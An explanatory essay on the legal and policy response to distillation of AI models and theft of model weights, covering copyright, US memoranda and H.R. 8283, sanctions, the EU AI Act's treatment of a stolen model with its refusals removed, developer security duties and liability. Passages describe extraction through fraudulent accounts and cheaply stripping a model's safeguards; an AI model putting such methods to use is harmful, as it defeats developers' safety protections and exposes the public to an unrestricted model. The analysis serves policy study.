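Claude's answers probably have no copyright for a distiller to infringe, because American copyright requires a human author and the US Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to protect purely machine-written text. Copyright would otherwise be the most convenient basis for a claim, since it binds even people who never agreed to any terms.

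The weights also have a weak claim to copyright, because a training program sets them and copyright doesn't cover processes or methods of operation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and explains what this means for open-weight licences. A developer can normally sue for copyright infringement when someone breaks a condition in a software licence, but if the weights have no copyright, the developer can rely only on contract. Moonshot, which requires large users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name, may then be unable to enforce this against a company that got the file from someone else and never accepted the licence.

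If a court did find a copyright, the distiller could claim fair use, which permits some copying for new purposes. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a court rejected that defence for a start-up that had copied summaries of legal cases to train a competing research tool. Anthropic would want to cite this ruling, but any argument that narrowed fair use for distillers would also help the next authors who sue Anthropic, because the company relies on fair use too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court accepted that training Claude on authors' books was fair use. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries, Fortune (2026) reports.

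European law has a separate right that protects investment in a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could cover weights, treated as a collection of numbers that can be retrieved one by one. That is doubtful because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about horse-racing data that only investment in gathering, checking or presenting existing data counts, and training creates the weights. Even if the right did cover weights, it belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral might claim it but an American company couldn't.

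In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used unfair competition law to protect the weights of a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The model runs a filter that turns people into comic-book characters, and a competitor had used a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. The case was between companies operating in China and involved copied parameters, so it is weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat an American complaint about distillation.

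### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments memorandum NSTM-4 on "adversarial distillation" (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). It committed the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American companies, helping them coordinate, developing good practice with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It created no offence or penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for the government to add specific accountability measures and to connect distillation with access to advanced chips.

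A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also covers stolen files. It directs defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing" companies to protect their leading models from theft and replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. That version would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold access through fraudulent accounts, and the department would publish the attackers' names. The president could then freeze their American assets, and a committee of officials would vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

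The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an amended version on 22 April, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

Despite its title, the bill as introduced does not clearly cover model theft, because its definition of an attack refers to querying a model. An intruder can copy the weights file without querying the model.

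Breaking a developer's ban on training with its model's answers also meets the definition, even without fake accounts. Any foreign person who does so counts as an "entity of concern", whichever country they live in. *s1*, a paper from an American university, fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 answers from Gemini. If a student in Paris did the same and Google's terms forbade it, the student would have carried out a model extraction attack.

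The vote on the Entity List applies only to attacks that happen after officials finish their first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not lead to a vote. The president could still freeze the companies' assets.

### Sanctions and export controls

The government doesn't need a new law to act against the accused companies. In its earlier article on distillation, Just Security proposed three steps of increasing severity. The first would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Listing an organisation requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy. A new presidential order would then stop American cloud companies from supplying the three with computing power for training. If the three carried on, the government would freeze their assets and cut them off from most dealings with Americans.

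*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China still recommended that the government penalize those responsible.

Zhipu's record suggests that the first step might achieve little. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing didn't prevent the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in mid-2026. It restricts what American companies may send to Zhipu, but a company that reaches Claude through a reseller's fake accounts is already hiding its identity.

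Restricting chips may hurt Chinese developers more. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

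According to the same report, Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. This is some of the first evidence that those defences have slowed a competitor, but it comes from one person, who also said the chip rule could delay the model further. Once both measures are in effect, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

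Governments can also control the export of models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. Such controls mostly restrict the developer and its customers. A thief who sent the weights abroad would also violate them, but taking the weights is already a crime.

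### Objections to these measures

Some critics accept that the fraud deserves punishment but think H.R. 8283 is badly drafted. The experts cited by Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news service, object that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. By editing its website, a developer could in effect decide what conduct exposes foreigners to federal sanctions. These experts would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add protections for open-source development and safety research.

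The critics also object to the evidence behind the public list, which could rest largely on what AI companies tell the government. The bill as introduced would forbid the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, so a listed company might never see the evidence against it. They want a public summary for every accusation. The mistakes in the September advisory's lists of models support their case, because a reader could find them only by checking the lists against public release dates.

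Sanctions would also affect American businesses. The House committees found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often without being able to trace them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that freezing a developer's assets would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on that developer's models. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more thoroughly. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, some of which the United States has little capacity to process.

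Defenders of the bill reply that its sanctions are optional. Just Security argues that a president could therefore offer not to impose them if a company stops copying models. Just Security's other proposal, which would cost much less, is for the government to tell American developers that they may exchange narrow security information, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. Developers share little information about distillers because they fear breaking competition law.

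### A stolen model on sale in Europe

European law deals with the altered copy more directly, because the EU's AI Act regulates models and services whatever their origin. The Act could therefore apply to a thief who takes the weights of a leading model, removes its refusals, and sells access to it as an unrestricted chatbot to customers in the EU.

The Act places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The thief put the altered copy on the market but didn't develop the model or have it developed, while the original developer trained the model but never offered this version. On a literal reading, the altered copy might have no provider.

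Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but the thief has probably done too little. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, so that one-third is 10^25. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the model uses 50 billion weights at a time and the thief fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, the change takes

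6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^18 operations

which is more than three million times below the threshold. Suppressing the refusals directly, without any training, would not count towards it at all. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars.

The Commission wrote the threshold for honest businesses that adapt another provider's model. It makes sense for them because the original provider has already documented the model, and a small change seldom justifies repeating that work. But a very small change to a stolen copy can make the original safety assessment worthless.

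Under a related rule in the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. This rule would apply to a thief who took a model that its developer didn't offer in Europe. The Commission could argue that it should extend to any stolen model, because the developer never agreed to the thief's sales either. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

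The chatbot is a simpler case because the Act treats a finished service as an "AI system", separate from the model inside it, and the thief clearly developed the service and sells it under his own name. The table shows the main duties of each role.

| Duty | Whom it binds | How the altered copy fares |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's training and publish a summary of the training data | Model provider | The thief has the weights but no record of how the developer made them |
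| Test for and reduce systemic risks | Provider of a very powerful model | The thief has removed one of the main protections |
| Keep the model secure | Provider of a very powerful model | Nothing suggests that the thief would |
| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it | System provider | Possible, but any marking done on the developer's servers is missing from the stolen file |
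| Not offer nudification apps | System provider | Depends on whether the model makes images |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, so the model in this example would qualify.

The ban on nudification apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but not chatbots that produce only text. If the stolen model makes pictures, precautions against such images would count in the seller's favour, but this seller has removed them.

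An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, added that ban and postponed other rules. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An employer could therefore use the altered copy to reject applicants next year before those duties take effect, although data-protection and discrimination law would still apply.

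The maximum fine depends heavily on whether the thief counts as a model provider or only as a system provider. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are the same for a system provider that fails to mark its output, but a small or medium-sized company faces whichever is lower. A thief whose business has a turnover of €2 million therefore risks up to €15 million as a model provider but only €60,000 as a system provider. The maximum fine for breaking the nudification ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which for the same small company comes to €140,000.

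### What the original developer owes

Developers have legal duties too, and a theft may reveal that they neglected them. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risks to protect them adequately against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes how to do this. Signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Anthropic's 2025 standard left out insiders with access to the systems that process its weights.

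A developer that signed the code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower on this point. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or moved without permission. But a developer must report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. It then has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. If a state copied a model and kept it for its own use, nobody could trace an injury to the theft, so the developer would not have to report it under this rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million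 per violation.

Companies listed on an American stock exchange also have to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of model weights would very likely be material for a company whose weights are among its most valuable assets.

### When people take the copy for the original

Someone harmed by an altered copy may want to sue the developer, which has more money and is easier to find than the thief. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes this difficult. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that it didn't put the product on the market. Someone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control is treated as the manufacturer of the changed version, so the thief would be responsible for what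 the altered model did.

In the United States, someone harmed by a stolen copy of a model could argue that the developer was negligent in guarding the weights. No court appears to have decided such a case. The victim would have to show that the developer should have foreseen both the theft and the harm, and developers have made this easier to show by warning publicly about both.

Damage to a developer's reputation is harder to repair. If the copier sells the altered model under the original's name, the developer can sue for trademark infringement, as EleutherAI might have done over the page that hosted PoisonGPT under a misspelling of its name. Trademark law helps less when the copier uses a new name but the model identifies itself as the original, or when a newspaper reports that a stolen version of Claude helped a criminal. If Anthropic had kept its logs long enough, it could then search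 them to show that the conversation never took place on its servers. The fingerprints and watermarks that can tie a copy to its source don't solve this problem, because the altered model does derive from the original.

### Reaching the copier

Most of these laws depend on somebody finding the copier and making them pay. Variant calls a claim against the Chinese companies "a right without a remedy", because an American court could rule for Anthropic but Chinese courts would be unlikely to enforce the judgment. American prosecutors could charge individual researchers, but the charges would have little effect unless the researchers travelled to a country willing to extradite them.

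The AI Act is even harder to enforce against an anonymous seller. It requires a model provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but someone selling a stolen model has good reason not to. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but the order does not affect copies that users have already downloaded, and if the model is shared by torrent, there is no operator to receive the order.

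Authorities and developers are more likely to succeed against the businesses that a copier depends on. A commercial chatbot needs servers, a way of taking payments and usually a web address, and the companies that supply these often operate in Europe or the United States. A court order can make them cut off a known seller. The distillation campaigns similarly depended on resellers, and H.R. 8283 would allow sanctions against foreign companies that knowingly provide fraudulent accounts. But resellers and web hosts are easy to replace. The House committees warn that companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into one product after another, until those using it no longer know where it came from.
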